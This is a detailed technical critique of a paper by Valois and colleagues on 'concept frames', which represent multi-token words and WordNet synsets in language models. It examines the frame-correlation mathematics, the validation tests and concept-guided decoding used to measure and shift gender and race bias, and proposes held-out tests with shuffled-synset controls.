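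The word (p, x, y) is (x, y) with one extra token in front. When the two are compared, the first position gives x·p, the second gives y·x, and the third token of the longer word has no partner. The correlation is again 0, as it is for two words with no token in common. German compounds could easily have this problem because they put the main noun last. A tokenizer might split "Kraftwagen" (motor car) into "Kraft" and "wagen", and "Personenkraftwagen" (passenger car) into "Personen", "kraft" and "wagen". The shared token "wagen" would then be second in one word and third in the other, so it would contribute nothing to their correlation.

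The opposite error occurs when unrelated words share a first token. In Gemma 2, "ad" and "admit" both start with the token "ad", so their correlation is 1/√2, or 0.71. The second token of "admit" doesn't affect this value, because "ad" has no second token to compare it with. Any two-token word that starts with the token "ad" therefore has the same correlation with "ad", whether or not it is a synonym.

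The table compares frame correlation with two alternatives that ignore token order. One is the cosine between the sums of the token vectors. The other is the Procrustes distance between subspaces, which is 0 whenever one subspace contains the other.

| Words | Cosine of the sums | Frame correlation | Ye and Lim's distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (x, y) and (y, x) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (x, y) and (p, x, y) | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
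| (x) and (x, y) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| (x, y) and (x, p) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |

Comparing words by their sums or subspaces still matches a word when an extra token precedes it, but cannot separate "admit" from "mitad", which have the same tokens in reverse order. Matching tokens by position would separate them, but would miss synonyms that share a token in different positions. Such synonyms are surely much more common than reversed pairs, so matching by position seems worse overall. Aligning words at their last token instead would miss a shared beginning whenever the lengths differ. Sliding one word along the other and keeping the best match would handle both cases, but it would complicate the averaging because every word in a set would need its own alignment.

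### Token vectors do not have length one

The norm √s is correct only if every token vector has length one under M. Raw token vectors are nowhere near that. Since M is the inverse of the vocabulary's covariance matrix, the average squared length of the centred token vectors under M is

trace(M Cov(u)) = trace(I) = d,

the number of dimensions. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, a typical length is therefore about 64. With raw vectors, the formula would give a typical single-token word a correlation of about 4,096 with itself.

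Two natural repairs can give different results. One divides each token vector by its length, so that every position counts equally. The other keeps the original lengths and divides the total by the overall lengths of the two matrices, so that longer token vectors count for more. For (x, 3y) and (x, 3p), the first repair gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.1. Valois and colleagues represent a single direction by a vector of length one, which suggests the first repair. They also use the score without normalising the vectors and call it a projection, which can be any size and so is not comparable to a cosine.

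### Solving for the concept frame

Given n words that share a concept, Valois and colleagues look for the frame S with the smallest total squared distance to them. Statisticians call such a point a Fréchet mean. They give S as many columns as the longest word has tokens; call that number k. For a word Wᵢ with kᵢ tokens, whose vectors are wᵢⱼ, the squared distance to S is

kᵢ + k − 2 Σ wᵢⱼᵀ M sⱼ.

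Only the last term depends on the choice of S, so minimising the total distance means maximising the sum of wᵢⱼᵀ M sⱼ over all words and positions. To compute it, pad every word with zeros to k columns and add the matrices. The result N is the padded sum. Its first column is the sum of all the first tokens, its second column the sum of all the second tokens, and so on. The quantity to maximise is then

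trace(Nᵀ M S),

which multiplies each column of N by the matching column of S and adds the results.

S needs some restriction, because doubling S would double the score. The derivation starts by requiring only that each column have length one. Each column could then be chosen separately, and column j would be the average of the jth tokens, rescaled to length one. In the last step, however, Valois and colleagues apply Peter Schönemann's 1966 solution to the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which also requires the columns of S to be perpendicular. They do not explain why a concept's columns should be perpendicular when a word's columns need only be independent.

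Because a concept frame must have perpendicular columns, a word can differ from its own concept frame. For example, a concept might be built from one word whose two token vectors have length one and are 60 degrees apart. The nearest frame with perpendicular columns turns each vector outward by 15 degrees, so the word's correlation with its own concept is 0.97 instead of 1. The difference is small if the token vectors are already close to perpendicular, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions would be.

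Schönemann's solution uses the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and a second rotation or reflection. Write

NᵀM = U Σ Vᵀ,

where Σ holds the stretch factors, called singular values. Dropping Σ leaves the matrix with orthonormal columns (perpendicular and of length one) that gives the highest score.

Valois and colleagues print this solution as S = UVᵀ, which has the wrong shape. N has d rows and k columns, so NᵀM has k rows and d columns. That makes U a k × k matrix and V a d × k matrix, and UVᵀ comes out as k × d. A frame has to be d × k, so the solution must be the transpose,

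S = VUᵀ.

This looks like a slip in notation rather than a flaw in the method.

The use of M is a more substantial problem. The decomposition makes the columns of S orthonormal under the ordinary dot product, but the distance formula measures length and angle with M. This mismatch affects even single-token words, for which N has one column, n, and the formula returns a rescaled M n. But the concept should be the average itself, which points along n. Multiplying a concept vector by M gives the steering vector of Park and colleagues, which is a different object. Whitening all the token vectors first removes the mismatch, because M then becomes the identity matrix and M n equals n.

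Computing a concept frame from words of up to four tokens takes only one sum and the decomposition of a four-column matrix, with no training. Valois and colleagues report building over 100,000 concept frames this way.

### What the first column contains

If the columns of N are already perpendicular, the decomposition only rescales them to length one. Otherwise it also turns them until they are perpendicular, and longer columns turn less. Suppose N has two columns, the sum of the first tokens and the sum of the second tokens, and they are 60 degrees apart. If they are equally long, each turns by 15 degrees. If the first is four times as long as the second, the first turns by about 6 degrees and the second by about 24.

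The first sum is often the longest, because every word has a first token and fewer words have a second, third or fourth. The first column of a concept frame is therefore essentially the average of the first tokens, adjusted to be perpendicular to the other columns.

The first token of a single-token word is the whole word, but the first token of "admit" is only "ad". The first column therefore averages the vectors of complete words and word beginnings, some of which carry little information about the concept. The second column averages the second tokens of multi-token words with zeros from the single-token words, so it includes no complete words.

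### When the solution is not unique

Averaging (x, y) with (y, x) shows how the method can break down. Both columns of the padded sum are x + y, so they point in the same direction, but the concept frame must have perpendicular columns. The score is

(x + y)·s₁ + (x + y)·s₂ = (x + y)·(s₁ + s₂),

and it is highest when s₁ + s₂ = x + y. Many pairs of perpendicular unit vectors have that sum. The frame (x, y) is one solution and (y, x) is another. A third is

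s₁ = (x + y)/2 + p/√2 and s₂ = (x + y)/2 − p/√2,

even though p has nothing to do with either word. In fact p can be replaced by any unit vector perpendicular to x + y.

These solutions have the same total score, but the frame (x, y) has a correlation of 1 with the first word and 0 with the second, while the solution containing p has a correlation of 0.5 with both. Software returns one of the solutions, though nothing in the data favors it over the others.

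Exact ties like this will be rare in a real vocabulary, but near ties are more plausible. If two columns of N are almost parallel, the smallest singular value is close to zero, and adding or removing one word can greatly change the directions of the columns. Such cases would be visible in the singular values, which the final formula discards.

### Synsets with mixed languages and lengths

A synset in the multilingual WordNet contains words from several languages, such as "car", "coche" and "automóvil". A tokenizer may keep one word in the synset whole, split another after two letters, and break a word in another script into single characters. The first column of the concept frame then averages a whole word, a fragment and a single character. Languages with more words in the synset also have more influence on the average.

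Differences in length cause trouble even when all the words share an informative token. Take three words, (x), (p, x) and (q, x), where x stands for "car" and the other tokens are modifiers in front of it. The padded sum has the columns x + p + q and 2x. After the decomposition, the concept frame is approximately

s₁ = 0.28x + 0.68p + 0.68q and s₂ = 0.96x − 0.20p − 0.20q.

Each two-token word has a correlation of 0.82 with this frame, but the one-token word (x) has a correlation of only 0.20. Although the token x occurs in all three words, most of it ends up in the frame's second column, where a one-token word has no vector to compare. A plain sum of all the token vectors, 3x + p + q, would have a cosine of 0.90 with x and 0.85 with each of the longer words.

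A single long word can also lower the scores of all the others. Suppose a synset has 99 two-token words and one four-token word. The concept frame gets four columns, and the last two come only from the long word. Because the decomposition rescales every column to length one, these two columns are as long as the first, which averages 100 tokens. The other 99 words therefore cannot have a correlation above √(2/4), or 0.71, with their own concept.

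In this example, the concept frame isn't the closest frame to the words if frames with fewer columns count as candidates. The two extra columns each add 1 to the squared distance of every word, for a total of 200 across 100 words. Matching the long word's last two tokens offsets at most 4 of that, so dropping both columns would reduce the total squared distance by at least 196.

The empty frame can also be closer to a set of words than any one-column frame. For example, five single-token words with perpendicular unit vectors each have a squared distance of 1 from the empty frame, for a total of 5. The best one-column frame has a dot product of 1/√5 with each word, which gives a total squared distance of about 5.5. So a concept frame is the closest frame only among those with k orthonormal columns, and k comes from the longest word in the set rather than from the minimisation.

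### Subtracting one concept from another

For a contrast such as woman minus man, Valois and colleagues use a combined concept, male⇒female, which they treat as the difference between two simpler concepts, "female" and "male". They do this because, with single tokens, the average difference over counterfactual pairs equals the average of the female words minus the average of the male words.

The algebra is right, but counterfactual pairs also control which words go into each average. In pairs such as king and queen, the two words match in language, number and much else, so those properties cancel in the subtraction. Two synsets need not match in this way. If the synset for "woman" had a larger share of Finnish words than the synset for "man", the difference between their averages would partly reflect language.

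For longer words, let A be the concept frame for "man" and B the one for "woman", each with k columns. The difference B − A generally does not have orthonormal columns, so Valois and colleagues replace it with the frame D that maximises

trace((B − A)ᵀ M D).

They solve this with the same decomposition as before, and the solution as printed needs the same transposition. If the solution is unique, swapping the two concepts reverses the sign of every column.

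In an appendix, Valois and colleagues interpret D as approximating the direction of the shortest path from A to B at its midpoint. This is correct for two unit vectors, because the shortest path along the sphere runs parallel to b − a at its midpoint. But the proof for frames uses a path of the form A exp(tΩ), where Ω is a k × k matrix. Multiplying A on the right by a k × k matrix only mixes the columns of A, or rescales the vector a if the frame has one column, so the path never leaves the subspace that A spans. It cannot reach B unless B spans the same subspace, which is unlikely for two different concepts in thousands of dimensions.

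Forcing the difference to have orthonormal columns creates a practical problem too. Suppose the frame for "woman" is (x, y) and the frame for "man" is (p, y). The concepts differ in the first position and agree in the second, so

B − A = (x − p, 0).

The first column of D is (x − p)/√2, as desired. The second column must also have length one, but the two concepts are identical in that column, so the data don't determine its direction, and any unit vector perpendicular to x − p is equally good.

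Small differences cause a similar distortion. If the second column of B − A were 0.01q instead of zero, the second column of D would be q. A difference of 0.01, which could be noise from the choice of words, would count as much as the real contrast in the first position. Keeping the singular values would prevent this, since they measure how large each part of the difference was before rescaling. The combined concept would no longer be an orthonormal frame, but word frames aren't orthonormal either.

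## Whether words match their concept frames

The concept-frame formula returns a frame for any set of words, even if they have nothing in common. So Valois and colleagues checked whether words resemble the concept frames of their own synsets. They ran one test on every synset and another on synsets containing words with the tokens "ism", "ment" or "ship".

### The projection test

Valois and colleagues used the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 families and the WordNet lemmas in each model's supported languages. They built a concept frame for every synset and computed the projection of each of its words onto that frame. The projection is the frame correlation without the division by length:

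Σ wⱼᵀ M sⱼ,

where wⱼ and sⱼ are the jth columns of the word frame and the concept frame. They also projected random frames onto the concept frames. The words had positive projections, while the random frames stayed near zero in every model family. Valois and colleagues take this as a sign that language models "inherently correlate" with WordNet.

The paper plots the result as distributions, and its text gives neither an average projection nor the number of lemmas tested. It gives only totals for the whole paper, which are over 50 million words and over 100,000 concept frames, or about 500 words per frame. The English part of WordNet has about 207,000 word senses in 118,000 synsets, or fewer than two words per synset, so the 50 million total probably counts many words more than once. The number of words in a synset matters because words in a small synset project strongly onto their concept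 frame even if they are unrelated.

### Why the projections come out positive

Valois and colleagues choose the concept frame S to maximise trace(NᵀMS), the total projection of the synset's own words onto S, where N is the padded sum of the words. If S is an allowed frame, so is −S, and its total has the opposite sign, so the maximum cannot be negative. It is zero only if the words sum exactly to zero. The average projection is therefore positive in practically any synset, even if its vectors are random numbers.

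Single words can still project negatively, but this is unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions. For single-token words of length one, a word's projection has the same sign as

1 + (the sum of its cosines with the other words).

A word's product with itself contributes 1 to the sum that determines its projection, so the projection is negative only if the word's cosines with the other words add up to less than −1. In a made-up synset of 100 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the other 99 cosines typically add up to something within about 0.16 of zero, so every "word" would almost certainly project positively.

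The projections can also be large. Take four perpendicular unit vectors a, b, c and e, which stand for four words with nothing in common. Their sum has length √4 = 2, so the concept vector is

m = (a + b + c + e)/2,

and a·m = 1/2. Each word projects 0.5 onto a "concept" that none of them shares. With n such words, the sum has length √n and each word projects 1/√n. That is 0.71 for two words and 0.1 for a hundred. A synset with a single one-token word gives 1, because the concept is the word itself.

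In an appendix, Valois and colleagues argue that when words share a concept, the error in its estimated vector shrinks in proportion to the same quantity, 1/√n. The error comes from whatever the words do not share. If they share nothing, the average is entirely error, with a length of 0.5 for four words and 0.1 for a hundred. Rescaling the concept vector to length one hides how short the average was.

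For real words, the average projection depends on how similar they are to one another. Let r be the mean cosine over all pairs of n unit vectors. The squared length of their sum is n + n(n − 1)r, and the total projection equals the length of the sum, so the average projection is

√[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n].

If four words have an average projection of 0.57, then r is 0.1. The words are slightly similar, and most of the 0.57 comes from including each word in its own average. So a positive projection means little unless the reader knows the size of the synset.

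Longer words raise the projection further, because it sums the values at each token position without dividing by the word's length. For example, if four unrelated three-token words have perpendicular unit vectors at each position, each word projects 0.5 per position, for a total of 1.5, though its normalised correlation is still 0.5.

The random frames are the wrong comparison because the concept frames were built from the words and not from the random frames. A fairer baseline would build concept frames from random frames and then project those same random frames onto them, which would give positive projections. Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem in work on hierarchical concepts, where a contrast with random vectors arose largely because a vector's product with itself isn't zero.

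Random numbers also lack properties that most dictionary words share. For example, the first token of a lemma usually marks the start of a word, and training may give such tokens similar vectors. Unrelated words could then project positively onto each other's concept frames for reasons other than meaning. A much more informative comparison would be how words project onto the concept frames of other synsets, which Valois and colleagues do not report.

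### Words containing "ism", "ment" or "ship"

Valois and colleagues added a second test to the published version of their paper. The token "ism" occurs in "criticism", "realism" and "journalism", so many unrelated words share its vector. They argue that this makes an averaged token vector a noisy estimate of any one concept, and that a frame avoids this by keeping the tokens separate. They took synsets with lemmas that contain "ism", "ment" or "ship" and compared how strongly words correlate with their concepts using averages and using frames.

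The correlations were generally higher for frames than for vectors, and Valois and colleagues conclude that frames represent concepts better. They acknowledge that some concepts correlate weakly with their words, although they claim in the plot's caption that frames do not have the problem with noisy tokens. The text does not include the average for either method or the number of synsets.

A frame with k columns does not necessarily fit its own words better than a single vector does, even though it has k times as many numbers. For example, if four two-token words have eight token vectors that are perpendicular to each other and of length one, each word has a correlation of 0.5 with the concept frame. Each word also has a cosine of 0.5 with the single vector made by adding each word's two token vectors and averaging the four sums.

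The scores differ if the vector method compares single tokens with the concept. The average of all eight tokens has a cosine of 1/√8, or 0.35, with each token. The frames then score higher, at 0.5 against 0.35, although the words have nothing in common. Valois and colleagues do not specify which version they used. They write that the vector method produces concepts that fail to correlate with the tokens used to build them, which suggests that they may have compared concepts with single tokens.

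The two methods also differ when words vary in length. Suppose that four unrelated words have one, two, three and four tokens, again with perpendicular unit vectors. Only the longest word has a fourth token, so the fourth column of the concept frame is identical to that token's vector. The third column averages two words, the second three and the first all four. From the shortest word to the longest, the frame correlations are 0.25, 0.38, 0.52 and 0.70. If each word is instead a single unit vector, all four cosines are 0.5. The frame score is therefore higher for longer words in a synset than for shorter ones, and a comparison of the two methods depends on the mix of lengths even if the words are unrelated in meaning.

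The two scores also use different normalisations. If Valois and colleagues applied their formula to raw token vectors, whose lengths are far above 1, the frame scores could also be far above 1 and would not be comparable with cosines.

A word frame and a word vector also belong to different mathematical spaces. Yao and colleagues argue that claims about such objects cannot be compared directly without an explicit map between the spaces. A higher number for one does not by itself make it the better representation.

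Shared spelling is perhaps a bigger concern. Suppose a synset contains "patriotism" and "nationalism", which a tokenizer splits into "patriot" + "ism" and "national" + "ism". If the three token vectors are perpendicular, the second column of the concept frame is u(ism), and each word has a correlation of 0.85 with the frame. Two words with no token in common would each score 0.71. The extra 0.14 comes from the shared spelling, since "tourism" and "cubism", split the same way, would also score 0.85 with a frame built from those two words.

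To show that frames handle tokens such as "ism" well, one would have to show that "nationalism" scores higher than "tourism" on the concept of patriotism. Correlations between concepts and their own words can't establish this.

It is also unclear how far results for three English suffixes carry over to other words. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe, an older set of word vectors, whose accuracy was reportedly 75% on one set of analogies but less than 30% on a larger set.

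### Explaining the low correlations

Valois and colleagues attribute some of the low correlations to WordNet. Lexicographers group words by dictionary meaning, and a model may group them differently, so a synset may not correspond to any concept the model represents. Valois and colleagues suggest that defining concepts from a model's activations might be more precise, though it would take more resources.

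The paper explains low correlations by saying that models' concepts may not match WordNet's. This is plausible, but it makes the test hard to fail, because the paper also treats high correlations as evidence that they do match. Without an independent measure of how well a synset fits a model, we can't tell whether a low correlation comes from a poor synset or a poor method.

Position matching could easily produce low correlations by itself, because it penalises differences in length and ignores tokens shared in different positions. Words with several meanings are also a problem. For example, "bank" has the same word frame in a synset about rivers as in one about money, so it may match neither concept well. This problem would affect averaged token vectors as much as frames.

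These explanations predict different patterns. If WordNet is the cause, the same synsets should score badly under both methods, including synsets whose words are all single tokens. If position matching is the cause, low scores should be concentrated in synsets whose words differ in token count. If multiple meanings are the cause, words that belong to many synsets should score lowest. Sorting the existing results by token count and number of meanings would help distinguish these explanations.

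### A fairer test

The most important change is to leave a word out of the concept frame before comparing it with the frame, as Park and colleagues did with their word pairs. The held-out score is zero for perpendicular vectors, however many words are in the synset, and it can be negative, so a word can fail the test.

The table gives average scores for single-token words, first with each word included in its own concept and then with that word left out. The difference is largest for small synsets. The last two columns are calculated as if every pair of words had a cosine of 0.1.

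| Words in the synset | Unrelated, included | Cosine 0.1, included | Cosine 0.1, left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Larger synsets appear to fit worse when each word is compared with an average that includes it. When the average leaves that word out, larger synsets fit better, as they should, because an average over more words is a better estimate of what the words share.

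Researchers would have to split the data by spelling rather than by dictionary entry. "Radio" is spelled the same in English, Spanish and Italian, so it usually has the same tokens in all three. If researchers hold out the English entry but keep the Spanish one, the concept frame still contains the word being tested.

The held-out test also needs a control with shuffled synsets. This control replaces every word in a synset with a word of the same language and token count from an unrelated synset, builds a concept frame from the replacements, and repeats the test. Any similarity that dictionary words have in general would also appear in the shuffled version, as would the effects of synset size, language and token count. A higher score for the real synsets would then have to come from something their words share.

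Rankings would be better than raw scores for comparing frames with vectors, because the two methods' scores have different scales. For each held-out word, each method would rank the concept of the word's own synset against those of 99 other synsets, matched for number of words and token counts. The comparison would then be how often each method ranks the right concept first, which guessing would achieve 1% of the time. The vector methods should include both the sum of each word's tokens and the average of all tokens in the synset.

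Synonyms often share word parts, especially across related languages, so the ranking test needs a separate control for spelling. One option is to rerun the test after replacing each token's vector with a random one, which stays the same wherever that token occurs. The random vectors contain no information about meaning, so any success rate above 1% must come from the tokenizer's splits. Another option is to test only held-out words that share no token with the rest of their synset. To control for suffixes, the wrong answers should include concepts built from other words with the same suffix, so that recognising "ism" isn't enough to find the right concept.

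Llama 3.1 allows an even stricter test. Valois and colleagues note that only two of its eight supported languages, Hindi and Thai, are not European. One could build concept frames from the six European languages, which all use the Latin alphabet, and test them on Hindi and Thai words. A match would be strong evidence of shared meaning, since the scripts have no letters in common. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a tokenizer may cut Hindi and Thai words into much smaller pieces, and position matching would then compare a fragment with a whole word.

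There appears to be no published replication of either original test, and no held-out result. On the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, Valois and colleagues link to public code, but the page lists no models, datasets or demonstrations that build on the paper, and nobody reports a replication in the comments. The held-out test would take little compute, because it needs only a tokenizer and a table of token vectors. Leaving out a word means subtracting its matrix from the padded sum and recomputing one small decomposition.

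## Reading and guiding text with a concept frame

Valois and colleagues also use concept frames to read the text a model is processing and to steer what it writes. In both cases, they compare a frame built from fixed token vectors with the model's hidden states.

### From token vectors to hidden states

Valois and colleagues treat the model's score for a token, u(y)·h(x), as a correlation and extend it from tokens to frames. For a concept frame S with k columns, they take the hidden states at the last k positions of the text, arrange them in order as a matrix H, and compute the frame correlation of S and H. With four columns and a text of t tokens, this gives

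ρ(S, H) = (s₁ᵀMhₜ₋₃ + s₂ᵀMhₜ₋₂ + s₃ᵀMhₜ₋₁ + s₄ᵀMhₜ) / 4,

where M is again the inverse covariance matrix of the token vectors.

They interpret the result as the logit, or log-odds, of the concept given the text. But the softmax defines probabilities only for tokens, so the model assigns no probability to a concept frame. A plain dot product with a one-column concept does have a meaning. If the column is an average of centred token vectors, the dot product is the model's average score for those tokens minus its average score for the whole vocabulary. If the column is a difference such as u(queen) − u(king), the dot product is the log-odds of the first word over the second.

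### Whether the whitening matrix belongs there

M is not involved in either of those meanings. Park and colleagues use M to compare concept vectors with one another, but they read a concept from a hidden state with an ordinary dot product.

Putting M between the two vectors can reverse the sign of their product. Suppose the token vectors spread ten times as far along the first axis as along the second, so that the covariance matrix has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and M has 0.01 and 1. Let u(queen) − u(king) be (1, 1) and the hidden state be (2, −1). Their dot product is 1, so the model gives "queen" about 2.7 times the probability of "king". With M in between, the result is 0.02 − 1 = −0.98, which wrongly indicates "king".

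The reading with M also depends on the choice of coordinates. Changing coordinates by a matrix A leaves s·h unchanged, but sᵀMh becomes sᵀM(AᵀA)⁻¹h, which generally has a different value unless A is a rotation or reflection.

The mistake is easy to make because whitening is correct for token vectors. It multiplies a token vector by M to the power ½, so a hidden state has to be multiplied by M to the power −½ to compensate. The two matrices then cancel in the ordinary dot product of the transformed vectors, as in the shared space that *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. M remains in the product only if one multiplies the hidden state by M to the power ½ as well.

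One can also group the product as (Ms)·h, which uses Park and colleagues' steering vector, Ms, as a probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language* (2026) treats whether the best direction for probing is also the best for steering as an open question. The answer seems to vary by concept. The two directions were more clearly separate for truthfulness and sentiment than for "unknown", a concept used to make models abstain from answering. Valois and colleagues' printed formula for the concept frame already multiplies the average by M, so the product multiplies a single-token concept by M twice.

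The length of the hidden states is a smaller problem. Dividing by 4 yields a correlation only if the hidden states have length one, but Valois and colleagues skip this normalisation in their plots and report projections, so a longer hidden state gives a larger reading. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that these lengths depend on position in the text and vary much more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen models. It also found that probes given only the length recognised concepts at close to chance. Llama and similar models rescale hidden states to similar lengths just before the final dot product, so the effect should be limited if H contains those rescaled states.

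### Which column meets which state

The formula pairs the first column of the concept frame with the oldest of the k states and the last column with the newest. This pairing is right for a word the model is about to finish. For example, if the text is "She had to ad" and the word is "admit", the state at "to" was used to score "ad" as the next token, and the state at "ad" is now used to score "mit". Apart from M, the formula adds the same two dot products as the log-probability of the whole word.

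One token earlier, at "She had to", the pairing is off by one. The newest state scores the first token of the next word, but the formula compares it with u(mit). It compares u(ad) with the state at "had", which scored the token "to". The formula is therefore suited to completing a word, not to starting one. The shift is larger for short words in a long frame. In a frame with four columns, the vector of a one-token word such as "king" contributes to the first column, which the formula compares with the state from three tokens earlier.

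*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* found that at the last token of a multi-token word, information about the current and previous tokens fades rapidly in the early layers. This makes another defence doubtful too, namely that each state stores the token at its own position, so that four states in a row could resemble the four tokens of a word.

### Top-k concept-guided decoding

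Valois and colleagues turn the reading into a way of choosing tokens. Here k is the number of candidate tokens, which is separate from the number of columns in the frame. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. Run the model on the text so far and keep the k most probable next tokens.
2. Append each candidate to the text in turn and compute the hidden states of the longer text.
3. Score each version against the concept frame.
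4. Keep the candidate with the highest score and start again from the longer text.

Their illustration starts with "I like" and the concept "vegetarian", and the algorithm picks "fruits" from the candidates "beef", "football" and "fruits". They give no numbers, so suppose the probabilities are 30%, 20% and 10%, and the concept scores are −0.2, 0 and 0.3. With k = 1, "beef" is the only candidate, so the output is "I like beef", the same as without guidance. With k = 2 the output is "I like football", and with k = 3 it is "I like fruits". The probabilities determine only which tokens are candidates, and the concept scores determine which candidate is chosen.

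The hidden state after "I like fruits" is used to predict the next token, so the score, its dot product with the concept's token vectors, reflects how strongly the model predicts such tokens next. It does not measure whether fruits are vegetarian. The two usually go together, but after "I never eat", the candidate "beef" could well score higher than "fruits", because "I never eat beef" leads more naturally to a word like "vegetarian".

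The equations have a more serious consequence. In Llama, Gemma and Phi models, the hidden state at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so appending a candidate leaves all the earlier states unchanged. With a four-column frame, three of the four terms in the score are therefore identical for every candidate. "Fruits" beats "beef" exactly when

s₄ᵀM h(I like fruits) > s₄ᵀM h(I like beef).

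The choice depends only on the fourth column, which is the average of the fourth tokens of the synset's four-token words, adjusted to be perpendicular to the other three columns. If a tokenizer split "herbivore" into "her", "b", "iv" and "ore", the word would contribute only "ore" to that column. Complete one-token words would affect the choice only through the adjustment. If the software follows the published equations, a frame therefore guides text through a single vector, the one that averages the fewest tokens. Comparing the new state with the first column instead would at least use a column whose average includes whole words.

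### What the measurements found

Valois and colleagues made their main measurements on Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to fit on one GPU, using two contrasts between concept frames: woman minus man and black minus white. They took questions from Aya, a multilingual instruction dataset, and added others from reading-comprehension datasets in Italian, German, Thai and Hindi to reach at least 1,000 prompts in each of the model's eight languages. They tracked the projection onto each contrast as the answers grew longer.

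All answers began with a projection near zero. Without guidance, the projections then became negative, toward "man" and "white". Guidance raised them, and higher k raised them more. For woman minus man, the projection settled around zero at k = 3. For black minus white, it became positive from k = 2 onward. Valois and colleagues conclude that the unguided model is biased and that guidance can remedy the bias.

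The algorithm picks tokens by the same score that the plots report, so the rise is not independent evidence that the text has changed in meaning. Given the same preceding text, the best-scoring of several candidates scores at least as high as the most probable one, so a direction with no meaning would show the same pattern. If the candidates' scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of two would average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three 0.85. A direct control would be to guide the model with random frames and plot the projections onto those frames. Better still, readers who do not know which answers were guided could judge whether the text is more about women.

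Valois and colleagues show some of the generated text. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe women, the unguided answer mainly listed family roles. Guiding the model with woman minus man made it emphasize biological traits, while man minus woman made it emphasize leadership and social standing. These differences are visible without the score, so they are better evidence than the curves, but they come from a handful of examples.

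Across models, the difference between guided and unguided projections was close to zero for most prompts, which Valois and colleagues expected because most of the questions have nothing to do with either contrast. The difference varied slightly more for woman minus man than for black minus white. Model size had little effect, although results for Phi 3 small varied a great deal. Valois and colleagues suggest that the similarity among smaller models indicates converging representations, but unnormalised projections from different models have no common scale. In a separate safety comparison, guiding with frames changed model behaviour more, on average, than guiding with single-token vectors.

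Valois and colleagues also report several drawbacks. Guided answers tend to be wordy, because a token that ends the text rarely has the highest concept score. High values of k lead to repetition and incoherence. They attribute this to top-k sampling in general, but guidance probably makes it worse. Ordinary top-k sampling draws candidates in proportion to their probability, so it seldom picks the twentieth most likely token. The guided version picks that token whenever it has the highest concept score. Adding the token's log-probability to the concept score would reduce the problem. Valois and colleagues suggest applying guidance only at selected points.

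### Hindi and Thai

With k = 2, guidance moved the projections in Hindi and Thai much further than in the other six languages. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the average effect was similar for most languages, but it varied more from prompt to prompt in Hindi and Thai. Valois and colleagues suggest that the model handles these two non-European languages less well.

The larger effect and the larger variance may have the same cause. The gain from picking the best candidate is proportional to the spread of the candidates' scores, so a language in which the top two tokens differ more will show a stronger response even if guidance works no better there. Tokenization could widen the spread, because candidates may be fragments of words in one language and whole words in another. The fourth column might also matter, because if Thai words supply many of the four-token lemmas in a synset, the column used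 to make the choice consists largely of Thai fragments. Different prompts are a less likely explanation for Thai, because its added questions came from the same dataset as the German ones, and German showed no such effect. The same comparison can't be made for Hindi, whose added questions came from a dataset that no other language used.

### Bias or offset

A negative projection in unguided text shows a bias only if a projection of zero means no bias. A plain dot product with u(woman) − u(man) meets this condition, because it is zero when the two words are equally likely to come next. The frame score includes M and sums several columns, so a score of zero doesn't mean the two words are equally likely.

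Hidden states also tend to share a common component. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) describes activations that lie well away from the origin, and subtracts their average over a broad set of texts to isolate a concept. Yao and colleagues note that shifting all the hidden states changes a probe's reading unless the probe includes an intercept to absorb the shift. Valois and colleagues centre the token vectors but not the hidden states.

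Every answer starts with a projection near zero, which is evidence against an offset that is the same everywhere. An offset could still develop as an answer moves from its opening into running text, where the model often predicts commas, articles and word endings. The states there could have a negative projection onto woman minus man for reasons unrelated to gender. In German text, for instance, a state that predicts the pronoun "man", meaning "one", would have a high dot product with the token for the English noun.

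One could check this by measuring the drift for many contrasts that should be neutral, such as table minus chair. If those drift just as far from zero, the drift toward "man" is little evidence of bias. The same check applies to English, where the projection onto black minus white stayed near zero at k = 2. Valois and colleagues take this as a possible sign of more careful fine-tuning.

Another problem with the black minus white contrast is the choice of synsets. Valois and colleagues used black.n.01 and white.n.01. In WordNet 3.0, black.n.01 is the colour, with "blackness" and "inkiness" as its other English members, while white.n.01 is a white person, with "Caucasian" as a synonym. The contrast therefore compares a colour with a group of people, and a drift toward "white" could simply mean that the answers mention people more often than colours.

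## How models assemble words from tokens

A word frame has one column for each of a word's tokens. Studies of hidden states support a competing account, called detokenization, in which the model combines the tokens into one vector at the position of the last token. Under this account, the word is still a list of tokens in the model's input and output, but the intermediate layers need not represent it as a list.

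Information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so a vector for the whole word cannot reliably form before the word's last token. When "admit" is split into "ad" and "mit", for example, the word could still turn out to be "adventure" at "ad".

Each layer has two parts, which both add their output to the hidden state at each position. The hidden state starts as the token's vector from a fixed input table. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, so only attention can combine information from a word's tokens.

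Elhage and colleagues introduced the term "detokenization" in a 2022 paper, separate from their paper on superposition. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025), they found neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which their tokenizer split into "Libert" and "arian".

### Token erasure

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at a word's last token still contains the individual tokens. Their main example is "northeastern", which LLaMA-2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these tokens means "north" or "east", so the word's meaning can't come from adding up the meanings of its tokens.

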